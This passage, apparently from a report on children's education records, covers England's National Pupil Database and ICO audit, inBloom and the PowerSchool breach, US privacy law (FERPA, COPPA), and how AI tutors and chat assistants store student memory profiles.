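A parent gives a school her address so it can contact her about her child. If immigration officers use it to find her, the address has gone to a new recipient for a new purpose, and under Nissenbaum's theory that flow needs its own justification. Enforcing immigration law is a legitimate task of government, but parents who fear enforcement may give a false address or keep a child at home, and the school then loses information it needs. The DfE's 2022 privacy notice still lists organisations "fighting or identifying crime" among possible recipients.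 The department now publishes the name of every organisation that receives personal data, with a short description of the project.

### The 2020 audit

Defenddigitalme and the civil liberties group Liberty complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, that several releases of pupil data between 2012 and 2017 had no legal basis. Computer Weekly reports that these complaints led to an audit of the DfE. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, the ICO made the audit compulsory because of the amount and type of data in the NPD and the ages of the people concerned. ICO staff visited the department's offices in London, Coventry and Sheffield between 24 February and 4 March 2020.

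The ICO found that the DfE was not prioritising data protection, and that this had severely affected its ability to comply with the law. It made 139 recommendations and classed over 60% of them as urgent or high priority. Schools Week's *DfE broke pupil data protection laws, damning ICO audit reveals* adds that the department didn't give people enough information about how it used their data. People who don't know that a record exists are unlikely to use their right to see and correct it.

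The Department for Education replied that it had reviewed its processes and greatly increased the number of staff who manage personal data. It was still publishing updates five years later, including its *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary* (2025), which covers its work in areas including training, data sharing and security.

### Age checks for gambling companies

While the regulator was preparing the audit, a newspaper revealed that Trustopia, an employment screening firm, had been searching the LRS. According to the ICO's *Department for Education warned after gambling companies benefit from learning records database* (2022), the firm looked up 22,000 learners between September 2018 and January 2020 to check their ages. It offered this service to companies including GB Group, which helped gambling companies confirm that their customers were over 18.

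Trustopia had told the DfE that it was the new trading name of Edududes Ltd, a former training provider, and the department let it use the database. At the time, 12,600 organisations had access. Nobody regularly checked how they used it, and the DfE learned of the misuse from the newspaper.

Trustopia could search 28 million records but looked up fewer than one in a thousand of them. The LRS keeps people's records long after they leave school, and in its letter to the department the ICO (2022) said only that some of the records concerned children. The ICO therefore overstated the case when its press release described the misuse of data on "up to 28 million children".

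An age check reveals little about a person, and it may have kept some children off gambling sites. But the people in the database didn't know about the searches, so they couldn't object. They or their schools had supplied the data for education, so using it for age checks was clearly secondary use.

In November 2022, the regulator issued a reprimand instead of the £10.03 million fine it had considered. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, explained that a fine would have had little effect because money paid by a government department goes back to the government. A large fine might still have embarrassed ministers. The company, Trustopia, had dissolved before the investigation ended, so it paid nothing either.

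The DfE removed access from 2,600 organisations. New users must now choose their reason for access from a list and estimate how many learners they will have each year. The department also looks for unusually heavy use. Such monitoring might well have exposed Trustopia, which had never provided government-funded training.

### What researchers learn from linked records

Researchers can use linked records to answer questions that no single school could. In 2024, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, used the NPD to study Sure Start, a network of centres that supported families with young children. Pupils who had lived near a centre for their first five years scored 0.8 of a grade higher in total across their exams at 16. Among pupils who qualified for free school meals, the gain was about three grades. The researchers needed to know where children had lived when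 they were small and how they did in exams more than ten years later. If they had relied on a survey, they would have lost touch with many of the poorest families in that time.

The institute also used school, university and tax records in a 2020 study of graduates' earnings. It estimated that about one in five students would have been better off financially if they hadn't gone to university. The people studied were only about 30 years old, so the researchers had to predict the rest of their earnings. If the DfE keeps the records until these people are 80, later researchers can replace the predictions with actual earnings. This is a good reason to keep exam results and degrees for a lifetime, but a weaker one for keeping every detail, such as why a pupil was suspended at 13.

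The Department for Education's (DfE) principles require researchers' projects to clearly benefit education or children's services. A panel that includes outside members assesses each application for NPD data, and each project must destroy its copy by a set date. Many researchers work inside a secure service at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and where possible the DfE replaces pupil numbers with codes that mean nothing elsewhere. Someone who knows a pupil's school, age and one unusual event might still recognise her, but the risk is much lower than with a named file.

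The gambling case is therefore weak evidence against research access. Trustopia never applied to this panel, because it had registered as a user of a different database, which organisations search by name.

### One number for every child

Child protection is a reason to combine records and also to use a shared number, because a misspelt name or an old address can prevent agencies from connecting what each knows about a child. The Department for Education's *The Children’s Wellbeing Bill* (2024) says that a single identifier and a duty to share information will help stop vulnerable children "falling through cracks in services".

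Parliament has now provided for both in the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*. Section 4 places a duty to share information on organisations including councils, health services and police, and ministers can add schools. An organisation under the duty must pass information it considers relevant to a child's safety or welfare to another such organisation when this may help the recipient protect the child or promote her welfare. The duty doesn't apply if sharing the information would harm the child more than not sharing it.

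Sharing information under the section doesn't breach any duty of confidence. Once the duty to share applies to Hanna's school, the school might have to tell the council what she told her tutor about her grandfather, and the section doesn't require it to ask her first. The council might send help sooner, but a pupil who knows about the rule may decide to tell her tutor nothing.

The Act also allows ministers to choose an identifier for all children, which the organisations would then have to include in their files when this is likely to help protect a child directly. Help through "a trial, study, audit or any other indirect means" doesn't count. In *NCB welcomes the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, the National Children's Bureau hopes the number will be key to analysing data on children at risk. The duty wouldn't apply to such analysis, but the analysis would become easier once many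 files contained the same number.

Section 4 doesn't set up a central file. In autumn 2026 a minister also rejected a coroner's call for a standard national safeguarding tool, but admitted that agencies must share information better (Lucas, 2026, *Coroner’s call for standard safeguarding tool rejected*). Separate files limit what one intruder can steal. But a common number makes them easy to combine, and privacy experts worry about what could happen if those numbers leaked. Combined files can also be misused, as when a Florida sheriff used school and child welfare records to list potential future criminals.

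### What is law, what is on trial and what is only planned

The identifier is one of several plans at different stages. In late 2026 they stand as follows:

| Plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Duty to share information about children | Law, but by September in force only for limited purposes |
| Single identifier | Law allows it, but ministers must still make regulations, due by 2029 |
| NHS number as that identifier | Pilots with Wigan and other councils |
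| "Data spine" for real-time school data | Proposal in a 2026 white paper, with pilots |
| Digital education record | Trial with school leavers in two regions in 2025 |

The NHS number, which identifies patients in the health service, has been the likely choice since December 2024. Lucas (2026) reports in *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems* that the DfE is now preparing to test it in schools' MIS software.

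The data spine would change the NPD's main source of data. Schools now send a fixed set of entries on set dates. Under the new system, schools' software would send pupil records, attendance, progress and assessments directly to the department, according to Schools Week's *Security woes risk Labour’s huge data push, ministers told*. Ministers believe head teachers could then compare their schools with others and the government could make decisions faster, Schools Week's *DfE wants to scrape real-time MIS data from schools* reports. A live feed might also record Hanna's months as a carer, which the yearly count would miss. But it could also send her D to the government, and schools would have less time to correct mistakes before the department received them.

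Jon Coles, who runs England's largest group of state schools, calls the plan an "extraordinary overreach" of government powers in Tes' *Sir Jon Coles* (2026). Claire Archibald, a lawyer who advises on education, told Schools Week that the central question is who will build and host the system, who will have access and on what legal basis. Security is also a concern, because in 2026 hackers stole more than 600,000 records, including school leaders' contact details, from the DfE's help portal and a database for a study-abroad scheme. *DfE pondered launching in-house MIS to save schools cash* (Dyson, 2026) reports that officials even considered providing schools with a government MIS. They wanted to spare schools the cost of a dispute between suppliers, but this could also have put schools' full pupil files on a government system. Most of these files are now on private companies' systems, which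 carry their own risks.

The digital education record would give pupils more control. In summer 2025, about 95,000 school leavers in Greater Manchester and the West Midlands could receive their exam results in an app and show them to a college. If pupils decide who sees the record, the app would restore an advantage of paper transcripts, which were usually sent only when the pupil asked.

Plans for AI are less definite. Privacy International reports that some school record systems already include AI for searching, chatbots and responses to student feedback. In 2024 the DfE announced a store of teaching materials and anonymised pupil assessments that companies could use to train AI tools. An anonymised assessment reveals far less than an NPD record, because it needn't contain anything about the pupil's family or past. The government has also opened a National Data Library, a single gateway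 to public data. Wray reports in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* that the library's first project concerns young children. Such a gateway doesn't by itself give anyone permission to train a model on pupil records.

The NPD contains nearly everything that Wisconsin used to predict which pupils would graduate, so a national at-risk label would be technically simple to produce. Producing one would be a secondary use of the data, since the DfE's stated purposes for the database are research and statistics.

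## inBloom and PowerSchool: student records held by companies

The United States has no national pupil database like England's. Schools and states keep their own records, mostly in software they buy from private companies. In 2013, a non-profit called inBloom tried to bring many of these records onto one platform, but it closed about a year later after protests from parents. PowerSchool, a commercial record system that thousands of school districts already used, kept growing. In December 2024, hackers stole the records of tens of millions of people from PowerSchool.

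### What inBloom was for

*The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) tells the project's history from interviews with 18 people connected with it. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation provided $100 million. By January 2013 the organisers counted nine states as members, with more than 11 million pupils.

Districts wanted help because their attendance, test results and special education files were in separate programs that couldn't exchange data. To use a new mathematics app, staff often had to download pupils' details, tidy them in a spreadsheet and upload them again. This could take weeks, and they had to repeat it for the next app, according to *InBloom's Collapse Shines Spotlight on Data-Sharing Challenges* (Herold, 2014). inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, told The Hechinger Report that teachers in one Massachusetts district had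 to log in to 20 different places to see test results. inBloom would store everything in one format and let approved apps connect to it, for about $2 to $5 per pupil.

The database had room for up to 400 items about each child, including health and disciplinary records. Dollars & Sense's *School Data Profiteering*, a critical magazine article, lists fields such as "Pregnant Teen", "Foster Care" and "Removed by Child Protective Services", though this doesn't show that any district filled them in. eSchool News' *K-12 student database jazzes tech startups, spooks parents* (2013) summarises a Reuters report, which found that the database already held files on millions of named children, some covering hobbies, career goals and attitudes toward school.

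### Why parents objected and inBloom closed

Leonie Haimson, who runs a New York campaign for smaller classes, became inBloom's best-known opponent. She and other critics feared that hackers would steal the data, companies would use it to sell products to children, and old records would harm pupils' later chances. Parents also learned that federal law let districts share the files with companies without parental consent.

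The evidence for these fears was uneven. inBloom said no company could see a pupil's data unless a district or state authorised it, and several people told Bulger and colleagues that inBloom's security was better than most districts'. Norman Siegel, a civil liberties lawyer, asked what remedies parents would have if the records leaked, which was harder to answer. Officials mostly replied to worried parents with technical details and assurances that they were obeying the law.

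Some parents saw a benefit in inBloom. Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York mother who works in data science, hoped it would finally show her what the school knew about her children. But inBloom's staff had few concrete examples of how it would help a pupil. The state education department's communications director kept asking for examples so he could explain the system to teachers and parents.

Louisiana withdrew from inBloom in April 2013. Kentucky, Georgia and Delaware then told Reuters that they had never committed to it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Student privacy issue arises with national record database*. The figure of nine states had therefore been too high from the start. That summer, Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance made Americans warier of large databases. By November only three states remained.

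New York was the most committed of inBloom's partner states. About 40 of its districts asked to leave, even though this could cost them federal money. In March 2014, legislators forced the state's exit by adding a clause to the budget that made it illegal to share identifiable pupil data with services like inBloom. inBloom announced its closure in April. Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017) attributes New York's exit to a lawsuit by parents, but a judge had dismissed that suit in February 2014.

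### What continued after inBloom

inBloom's closure ended one plan for a shared store across several states, but companies kept collecting and combining pupil records. FunnyMonkey's *Follow Up Thoughts On inBloom Panel at Privacy Academy and CSA Congress* describes inBloom as a new supplier in an established market. When inBloom closed, Herold reported, more than 3,600 districts used eScholar, which combines each client's data in a central warehouse. About 4,500 used PowerSchool, then owned by the publisher Pearson. The start-up Clever already connected 20,000 schools, but it is a weaker example because it only passed class lists to learning apps and said it would never build a data warehouse.

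Parents' objections helped prompt state legislators to introduce more than 400 bills on student data in the following years, and by January 2017, 323 companies had signed a voluntary privacy pledge. But companies could also conclude that openness invites criticism, since inBloom had published its code and announced its plans at a conference. Bulger and colleagues found that later systems tended to be closed and proprietary, and that districts adopted them piece by piece. Bulger told Campus Technology that most current products would fail the tests the public had applied to inBloom.

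### What PowerSchool holds

PowerSchool's main product is a student information system, the American equivalent of the school software that feeds England's national database. It can store a pupil's name, address, birthday, Social Security number and health concerns, according to Campus Safety's *PowerSchool Data Breach* (2025). It can also hold disability records and notes on which parent has custody. The company also sells software for coursework and data analysis, and in 2021 it bought Naviance, which students use to plan for college and careers. A district that buys several of these products can therefore have one supplier for most of a pupil's profile. PowerSchool serves over 18,000 school organisations with more than 60 million students, according to TechTarget.

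Legally, these are thousands of separate collections, each belonging to a district or school. But they were less separate in practice, because PowerSchool's support staff needed access to them to fix problems.

### The breach

The hackers used a stolen login to enter PowerSource, PowerSchool's customer support website. There they reached a maintenance tool that let them copy data from one district's system after another. PowerSchool discovered the breach on 28 December 2024 and told its customers on 7 January. The security firm CrowdStrike later found that somebody had entered the support site months earlier, between August and September. Campus Safety reports that CrowdStrike's audit showed PowerSchool had failed to take basic precautions.

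PowerSchool hasn't published a total, and the available figures come from people with an interest in them:

| Who gave the figure | People affected |
|---|---|
| The hackers, in their ransom demand | 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers |
| People suing PowerSchool | About 50 million in all |

The Tom's Guide article *More than 70 million students and teachers had their personal data stolen* uses the hackers' figure. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate, but they also had the data and could count it. Neither total separates current students from former ones. Even the lower total is over four times the number of pupils in inBloom's nine states.

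Many of the records were old. SecurityWeek reports that several districts in the United States and Canada said the hackers had taken all the historical data in their systems. The Toronto District School Board told families that the stolen data might go back to 1985. Someone who left school there in the 1980s would have been in her fifties when she learned that her record had been stolen from a company she had probably never heard of. According to BeyondMachines, a website that collects reports of security incidents, the breach also affected schools that had stopped using PowerSchool.

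PowerSchool didn't exist in 1985, so somebody must have copied Toronto's older records into it. Schools can have good reasons to keep such records. Ontario requires them to keep a pupil's transcript for 55 years after she leaves, and she may need it as an adult to prove her qualifications. But she doesn't need her childhood address or medical notes in the same live system. A district could move the transcript to a separate archive and delete the rest.

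The risk of a breach grows the longer records are kept, even if each year's risk is small. If a system has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one is about 5% over five years and about 33% over forty (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Deleting old records also limits the damage if a breach does happen, whether through a stolen login or an open folder like the one at Alpha School.

### The ransom and the prosecution

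The hackers demanded about $2.85 million in Bitcoin and threatened to publish the data worldwide. PowerSchool paid, hoping they would delete it. SecurityWeek reports that they kept it and then tried to extort school districts in both countries. PowerSchool may have had no better option once the data was stolen, but it could not check whether the hackers had deleted every copy.

Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, pleaded guilty in 2025 to this attack and to extorting a telecommunications company. That October, a judge sentenced Lane, then 20, to four years in prison. He must also pay over $14 million in restitution, according to *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). Lane had returned about $160,000, and most of the ransom money was still missing. The sentence couldn't restore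 anyone's privacy, because pupils can't change their dates of birth or medical histories.

### What FERPA gives families

The federal education records law, FERPA, applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education. It defines an education record as one that directly relates to a student and that the school, or somebody acting for it, maintains. A teacher's private notes don't count if she uses them only as a memory aid and shows them to nobody except a substitute. If Hanna went to an American school, her tutor's private notes about her grandfather could fall under this exception, but they would become part of her record once he typed them into the student information system.

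Software has probably increased the amount of student work that counts as an education record. In 2002 the US Supreme Court decided that a quiz pupils mark for one another isn't an education record, at least until the teacher enters the score in a grade book. Learning software may store every practice attempt under the pupil's name immediately. If the company keeps this log on the school's behalf, the attempts seem to be education records from the start.

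Parents hold the rights until the student turns 18 or enters college, when the rights pass to the student. Because Hanna is 15, her mother would need to ask for her file, and the school would have 45 days to show it to them. Her mother could also ask the school to correct an inaccurate or misleading entry, and request a hearing if it refused. She couldn't use this procedure to argue that Hanna deserved a better mark than a D, but she could challenge a D entered by mistake. It is less clear whether she could challenge an inferred label such as "disengaged", since the school might call it a judgement and the family might call it a factual error.

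FERPA does contain one useful protection against lost context. A parent who loses the hearing may add a statement to the record. The school must keep the statement as long as it keeps the disputed entry, and must include it whenever it shares that entry. Hanna's next school could then see an explanation of her attention score. But few parents are likely to go through a hearing just to add two sentences, and the software may have nowhere to display them.

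A school normally needs written consent to give identifiable records to outsiders. It can avoid this by treating a company as a "school official", provided that:

- the company does work the school would otherwise give to its own employees;
- the school has direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records;
- the company uses the records only for the agreed purpose and doesn't pass them on without permission.

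This exception lets a district run its software without collecting thousands of signatures. A school could hardly keep a register if every family had to agree to the supplier, but the exception also leaves parents with no say in the choice. The main safeguard is the condition about direct control, which schools usually meet through a contract. The people suing PowerSchool allege that the stolen login belonged to an employee of Movate, a PowerSchool contractor. Districts had contracts with PowerSchool, not Movate, so they had little practical control over that employee's account.

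Families can't enforce any of this in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that FERPA doesn't give individuals a right to sue. They can complain to the Department of Education, which can bar a company from receiving a school's records for at least five years or withdraw the school's federal funding. The department has never withdrawn funding on these grounds, and doing so would mainly hurt the pupils. FERPA also lacks a general right to have records deleted, which European law provides in some circumstances.

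### The children's online privacy rule

Another federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), applies directly to companies and requires them to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has long allowed schools to consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for education.

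The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely and must write down how long they will keep it and why. They need separate consent to disclose the data to others, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The rule now also covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and face templates. The FTC had proposed writing schools' power to consent into the rule, but left it out while the Department of Education considered changes to FERPA.

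COPPA's limit on retention addresses the long storage of records that made the PowerSchool breach so large, but it would have protected few of those records. This is because COPPA covers what a company collects from a child, and school staff or parents supply most of the data in a student information system. The law also covers only children under 13, so it would not protect anything Hanna typed last week.

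The FTC can also act against careless companies under general consumer law. In December 2025 it announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, whose 2021 breach exposed data on more than 10 million students, K-12 Dive (2026) reports. According to the FTC, the hacker used the login of an employee who had left over three years earlier. The settlement requires Illuminate to delete data it doesn't need and to publish a schedule for deleting the rest. In 2023 the FTC accused another company, Edmodo, of using children's data for advertising and leaving it to schools to obtain consent. The agency imposed a $6 million penalty but suspended it because Edmodo couldn't pay.

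### Lawsuits over breaches and over use

Since families can't sue under FERPA, their lawyers rely on other laws, such as negligence and wiretapping laws. More than fifty lawsuits over the PowerSchool breach are now before one federal judge in California. In March 2026, he allowed students, parents and teachers to continue with several claims against the company, including negligence, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents them. KTMC, another plaintiffs' firm, reports that school districts may pursue claims for breach of contract.

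The plaintiffs also blame Bain Capital, the investment firm that completed its purchase of a majority of PowerSchool in October 2024. They allege that Bain weakened the company's defences by pushing it to cut staff and move security work abroad. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let part of this case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital’s Motion* (2026). At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the order doesn't establish that Bain did anything wrong. According to the order's timeline, the hackers first got in before Bain owned the company, but the plaintiffs answer that Bain already had a say in major decisions.

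Other cases concern what PowerSchool itself did with data. A Chicago student known as Q.J. sued in 2023 over Naviance, alleging that it contained software from an analytics company, Heap, that captured students' communications without their consent. The defendants, who include Chicago's school board, deny wrongdoing but agreed in early 2026 to pay $17.25 million. PowerSchool identified more than 10 million people who might qualify. According to the settlement website, lawyers may seek up to 37% of the fund after certain costs. If everyone claimed, each would get about a dollar, but far fewer people usually claim, so actual payments should be higher.

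The other terms may matter more. Heap must delete these students' data, including backups, once the court gives final approval, which it was due to consider in August 2026. For two years, PowerSchool may use outside analytics software in Naviance only if a committee that PowerSchool itself sets up decides that this is lawful. Chicago must require its suppliers to swear every year, under penalty of perjury, that they believe they are keeping to their contracts.

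In a broader case, Emily Cherkin, a parent, accuses PowerSchool of profiting from data that children have to provide. In March 2025, Judge James Donato dismissed some of her claims but let those for invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment go forward. He wrote that a reasonable person could find the company's conduct highly offensive if Cherkin's allegations were true. ParentMap quotes him describing the data as shared by pupils "as part of their legally required education". He treated compulsory schooling as a reason to look more closely at a company's claim to have consent.

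Another judge reached a different result in a similar case, dismissing a suit against Renaissance Learning in February 2026 because the parents hadn't described their claims adequately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026). Neither judge has ruled on what the companies did, and it remains unclear how far American law limits a supplier's own use of school data.

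### Who can bargain with the company

PowerSchool told K-12 Dive that schools and districts "own their data" and that it doesn't sell student data or use personal information beyond what a district, parent or student has authorised. On paper, the people around one record have these powers:

| | District | Parent | Student under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the record | Yes | Yes, on request | Usually through a parent |
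| Correct it | Yes | Can request a correction and a hearing | Through a parent |
| Negotiate the supplier's terms | Yes | No | No |
| Change supplier | Yes, at a cost | Only by changing schools | No |
| Sue the supplier | For breach of contract, among other claims | Not under FERPA | Not under FERPA |

The company's reply is partly right. A district chooses what to put into the system and can delete old records, as Toronto could have done. Families would also be worse off if the supplier owned the data outright. But ownership gives a district little control over things it can't observe, such as who uses a maintenance account or what analytics software sends elsewhere. A small district has no security staff to inspect a company with 18,000 customers, and the company would lose little if that district left.

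Schools can change supplier, but the process is slow because they need a working register while they move years of records. North Carolina has left PowerSchool for a competitor, but it had chosen the new system before the breach and moved its schools over in stages.

Even the country's largest district has made little use of its bargaining power. In October 2026, New York City's education panel voted to extend a PowerSchool contract for reporting staff absences. All 13 mayoral appointees voted in favour and all five parent-elected members voted against, according to Haimson (2026), in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again it has little*. Haimson, who had campaigned against inBloom, also spoke against this contract. By her account, the city had paid PowerSchool $4.4 million since the breach became public. City officials told the panel that the breach raised no major security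 concerns and that the company's earlier work had been satisfactory.

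## AI tutors that keep a memory of the student

An AI tutor can create records about a student from what she types while learning, whereas school staff and parents supplied most of the records that hackers stole from PowerSchool. Most new tutors run on large language models, programs that generate text and keep nothing between conversations unless a developer adds storage. With stored notes, a tutor can continue last week's work without asking the student to explain it again. The notes can also grow into a profile that determines how the software teaches her for years.

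### How ECNUClaw turns a conversation into a profile

*ECNUClaw* (Zhou, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes each step of this process for an open-source framework for building schoolchildren's AI tutors. Its developers, at East China Normal University in Shanghai, haven't yet tested it with pupils.

After each message, the software searches the pupil's side of the conversation for keywords and updates a profile with five dimensions:

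| Dimension | What the profile stores | Example of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Level of thinking, weak topics | "Don't understand" near "fractions" makes fractions a weak topic |
| Behavioural | Number of sessions, frequency of questions | Each session adds one to the count |
| Emotional | Mood, motivation, self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) | "Can't" lowers self-efficacy, "got it" raises it |
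| Metacognitive | Reflection, preferred way of learning | "Let me think" raises the reflection score |
| Contextual | School year, subjects, goals | The software copies these from a form |

A second set of rules turns the profile into teaching instructions. If self-efficacy falls below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the tutor should encourage the pupil more, make the work easier and avoid correcting errors directly. If motivation rises above 0.8, the tutor should set harder work. If the pupil has more than three weak topics, the tutor should go back to the basics. The software puts these instructions and a summary of the profile into the system prompt, text that the language model receives along with the pupil's message.

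In one of the developers' examples, a pupil writes that she keeps getting fractions wrong and will never understand them. The software subtracts 0.1 from her self-efficacy score. If her score had started at 0.5, three such messages would take it below 0.3.

In another example, all the subject tutors share one profile. When a pupil moves from mathematics to science, the science tutor promises to "keep the numbers light" because the pupil found fractions frustrating that afternoon. This may be kind, but the lesson is about density, which is mass divided by volume, so the pupil loses some useful practice in division.

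A teacher can read the instructions in the system prompt and see why the tutor is going easy on a pupil, which is an advantage over software that adapts in ways nobody can inspect. But the pupil doesn't see the updates. The software can also produce a report for teachers or parents, with an overall score and one for each dimension. A parent who saw a low emotional score couldn't tell that it came from a few sentences about fractions.

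ECNUClaw keeps the profile in a database on the user's computer, but each time the tutor answers, it sends a summary of the profile to the company that runs the language model.

### What the rules discard

ECNUClaw measures a pupil's level of thinking with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale whose first three levels are remembering, understanding and applying facts. The phrase "what is" counts as remembering, "why" as understanding and "how to solve" as applying. The software keeps the highest level it detects in the conversation.

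Suppose Hanna, the invented pupil from earlier sections, asks the tutor what a quadratic equation is and why it can have two solutions, then writes, "I don't know how to solve number 4." The rule then sets her profile to "apply". It discards the order of her questions, how often she asked each kind and which exercise she was working on, and it never records whether she solved anything. She was asking for help, but the rule counts "how to solve" as a sign of skill, so the tutor gives her varied practice and steers her towards analysis while she is stuck on the first step.

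If an AI tutor kept a student's latest level instead of her highest, it would lose different information. It could also store her sentence next to the level so that a teacher could check the entry, but it would then keep more of what a child said while confused.

One of the developers' examples shows a similar problem with emotions. A fifth grader has memorised a classical Chinese poem, and the tutor asks what the poet might feel so far from home. The pupil suggests loneliness, "like I want to go home but I can't", and the tutor praises this as real understanding. But "can't" is on the published list of words that lower self-efficacy. If the software applied its rule to the English sentence, this good answer would count as evidence that the pupil doubts herself.

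Zhou and colleagues call keyword matching their most significant limitation and want to replace it with software that compares meanings. That would probably fix the mistake about the poem, but it wouldn't help with facts the pupil never typed, such as the illness of Hanna's grandfather.

More advanced systems also have trouble deciding what to keep. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 users who talked to an AI assistant over more than a year, about both long projects and passing matters. Memory worked much better when the researchers told the system which conversations to skip, but only a little better when the system had to decide for itself. A tutor with the same weakness could store one bad week as if it were a lasting fact about the student.

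### What commercial assistants store

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as email, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that study mode, which asks questions and gives hints before answers, may use a student's remembered goals, preferred style of explanation and previously studied topics. These memories aren't always right. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI's own score for long-term accuracy was 75.1% in 2026, up from 52.2% in 2025.

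A student with a personal account can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, type in corrections, delete saved memories or switch memory off. These controls are useful but easy to misunderstand:

- The summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use.
- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source.
- Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the student has to remove both.
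- Temporary chats create no memories, but study mode doesn't work in them.

A student who wants to use study mode without adding to her profile has to turn memory off altogether. If she is a teenager with a linked account, a parent can manage some of these settings for her.

When a school or university provides the account, it has more control than the student. Administrators of ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities and schools, may be able to read, export, keep or delete students' chats and files, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. They may also have access to memories. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, an older announcement for business customers, lists memories among the data in its compliance records, and OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* shows that Edu customers can now use the same service. Only the institution's workspace owner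 can grant access to the messages themselves.

Google gives institutions similar powers over its assistant, Gemini. Google (2025) announced that administrators of education accounts can search the chats of up to 5,000 users at once and export them. Khan Academy is more open about who can read chats with its tutor, Khanmigo. It tells every child that parents and, where applicable, teachers and school administrators can see them. Parents get the full transcripts, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* In a webinar transcribed on Amara, a presenter also shows teachers a tool that summarises a student's chat history.

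Adults have good reasons to read a pupil's chats with an AI tutor. A transcript may show that the pupil is in distress or that the tutor has taught her something false. It can also show a teacher why she got a low score, which a summary may leave out. But a pupil who knows that her teacher may read the chat has a reason not to ask questions she thinks are stupid.

The institution also mainly determines how long chats are kept. Google's *Pre-configure the Gemini app conversation history admin setting* (2025) gave the default for the Gemini app as 18 months. Chats in the Gemini panel beside documents and email are kept indefinitely unless administrators choose automatic deletion after three months, 18 months or three years, according to a Google notice copied by Devicebase.

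Deleting a chat may only hide it from the student. Some institutions archive Gemini chats in Vault, Google's service for keeping and searching records. According to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*, a chat that a student deletes stays in the archive for as long as the institution's rules require. Gemini displays a message about this. Students using ChatGPT Edu may also be unable to take their chats with them, because export is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*.

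### Stored and visible memory in the ForgetMeNot audit

Students can correct a stored memory only if they can find it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how much five popular assistants reveal of the memories they store. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened free accounts and wrote as two invented people, each with 83 personal facts about topics such as health, family and failed exams. They mentioned these facts while asking for ordinary help and never asked the assistants to remember anything. They chose unusual details to make lucky guesses less likely.

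The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memories. They looked for the facts on the memory page, asked the assistant in general what it remembered, and finally asked about each fact separately. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of facts out of 83:

| | Memory page | General question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
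| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

On average, the memory pages showed 21 percentage points less than the separate questions. For the five assistants together, the pages showed about half as many facts (86 compared with 174).

Next, the researchers deleted the memories too and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still disclosed the correct fact in 26.7% of its answers to the separate questions, Copilot in 23.8% and Replika in 13.4%. Claude did so in 0.6% and Gemini in none, although both disclosed a few facts in response to trickier prompts. A longer wait might have lowered these rates, since OpenAI warns that deletion can take time and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

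Another problem was that the share of facts Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65% when the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases like "remember this". Students often paste in worksheets and teachers' emails, and many of these contain similar phrases.

The audit covered free consumer accounts, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT Edu or a school's Gemini accounts behave, and companies change these features often. Schools still have reason to test what they tell students. ECU's *Tutorial*, a university guide to ChatGPT Edu, says that when memory is on, users can expect to be able to check what it has saved and change or remove it. If the Edu version has the same gap, a student could follow this advice and still miss much of what the software has stored.

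### Carrying a skill estimate into a new course

Supporters of lasting profiles want one tutor to use what another has learned about a student. *Learning Context* (Liu, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for such a profile at Rice University and OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. A new tutor could get a "warm start" by reading the profile, so the student wouldn't have to prove her needs again. Tutors would exchange the data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside sources.

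For skills, the value of a warm start can be calculated with Bayesian knowledge tracing. This long-established method estimates from a student's right and wrong answers whether she has mastered a skill. It uses four probabilities:

- *p*, the current estimate that she has mastered the skill
- *g* (guess), the chance of a correct answer without mastery
- *s* (slip), the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery
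- *t* (learning), the chance that she masters the skill while working on the question

After a correct answer, the software first revises its estimate to *q*:

q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After a wrong answer, it uses this formula instead:

q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for learning:

new p = q + (1 − q)t

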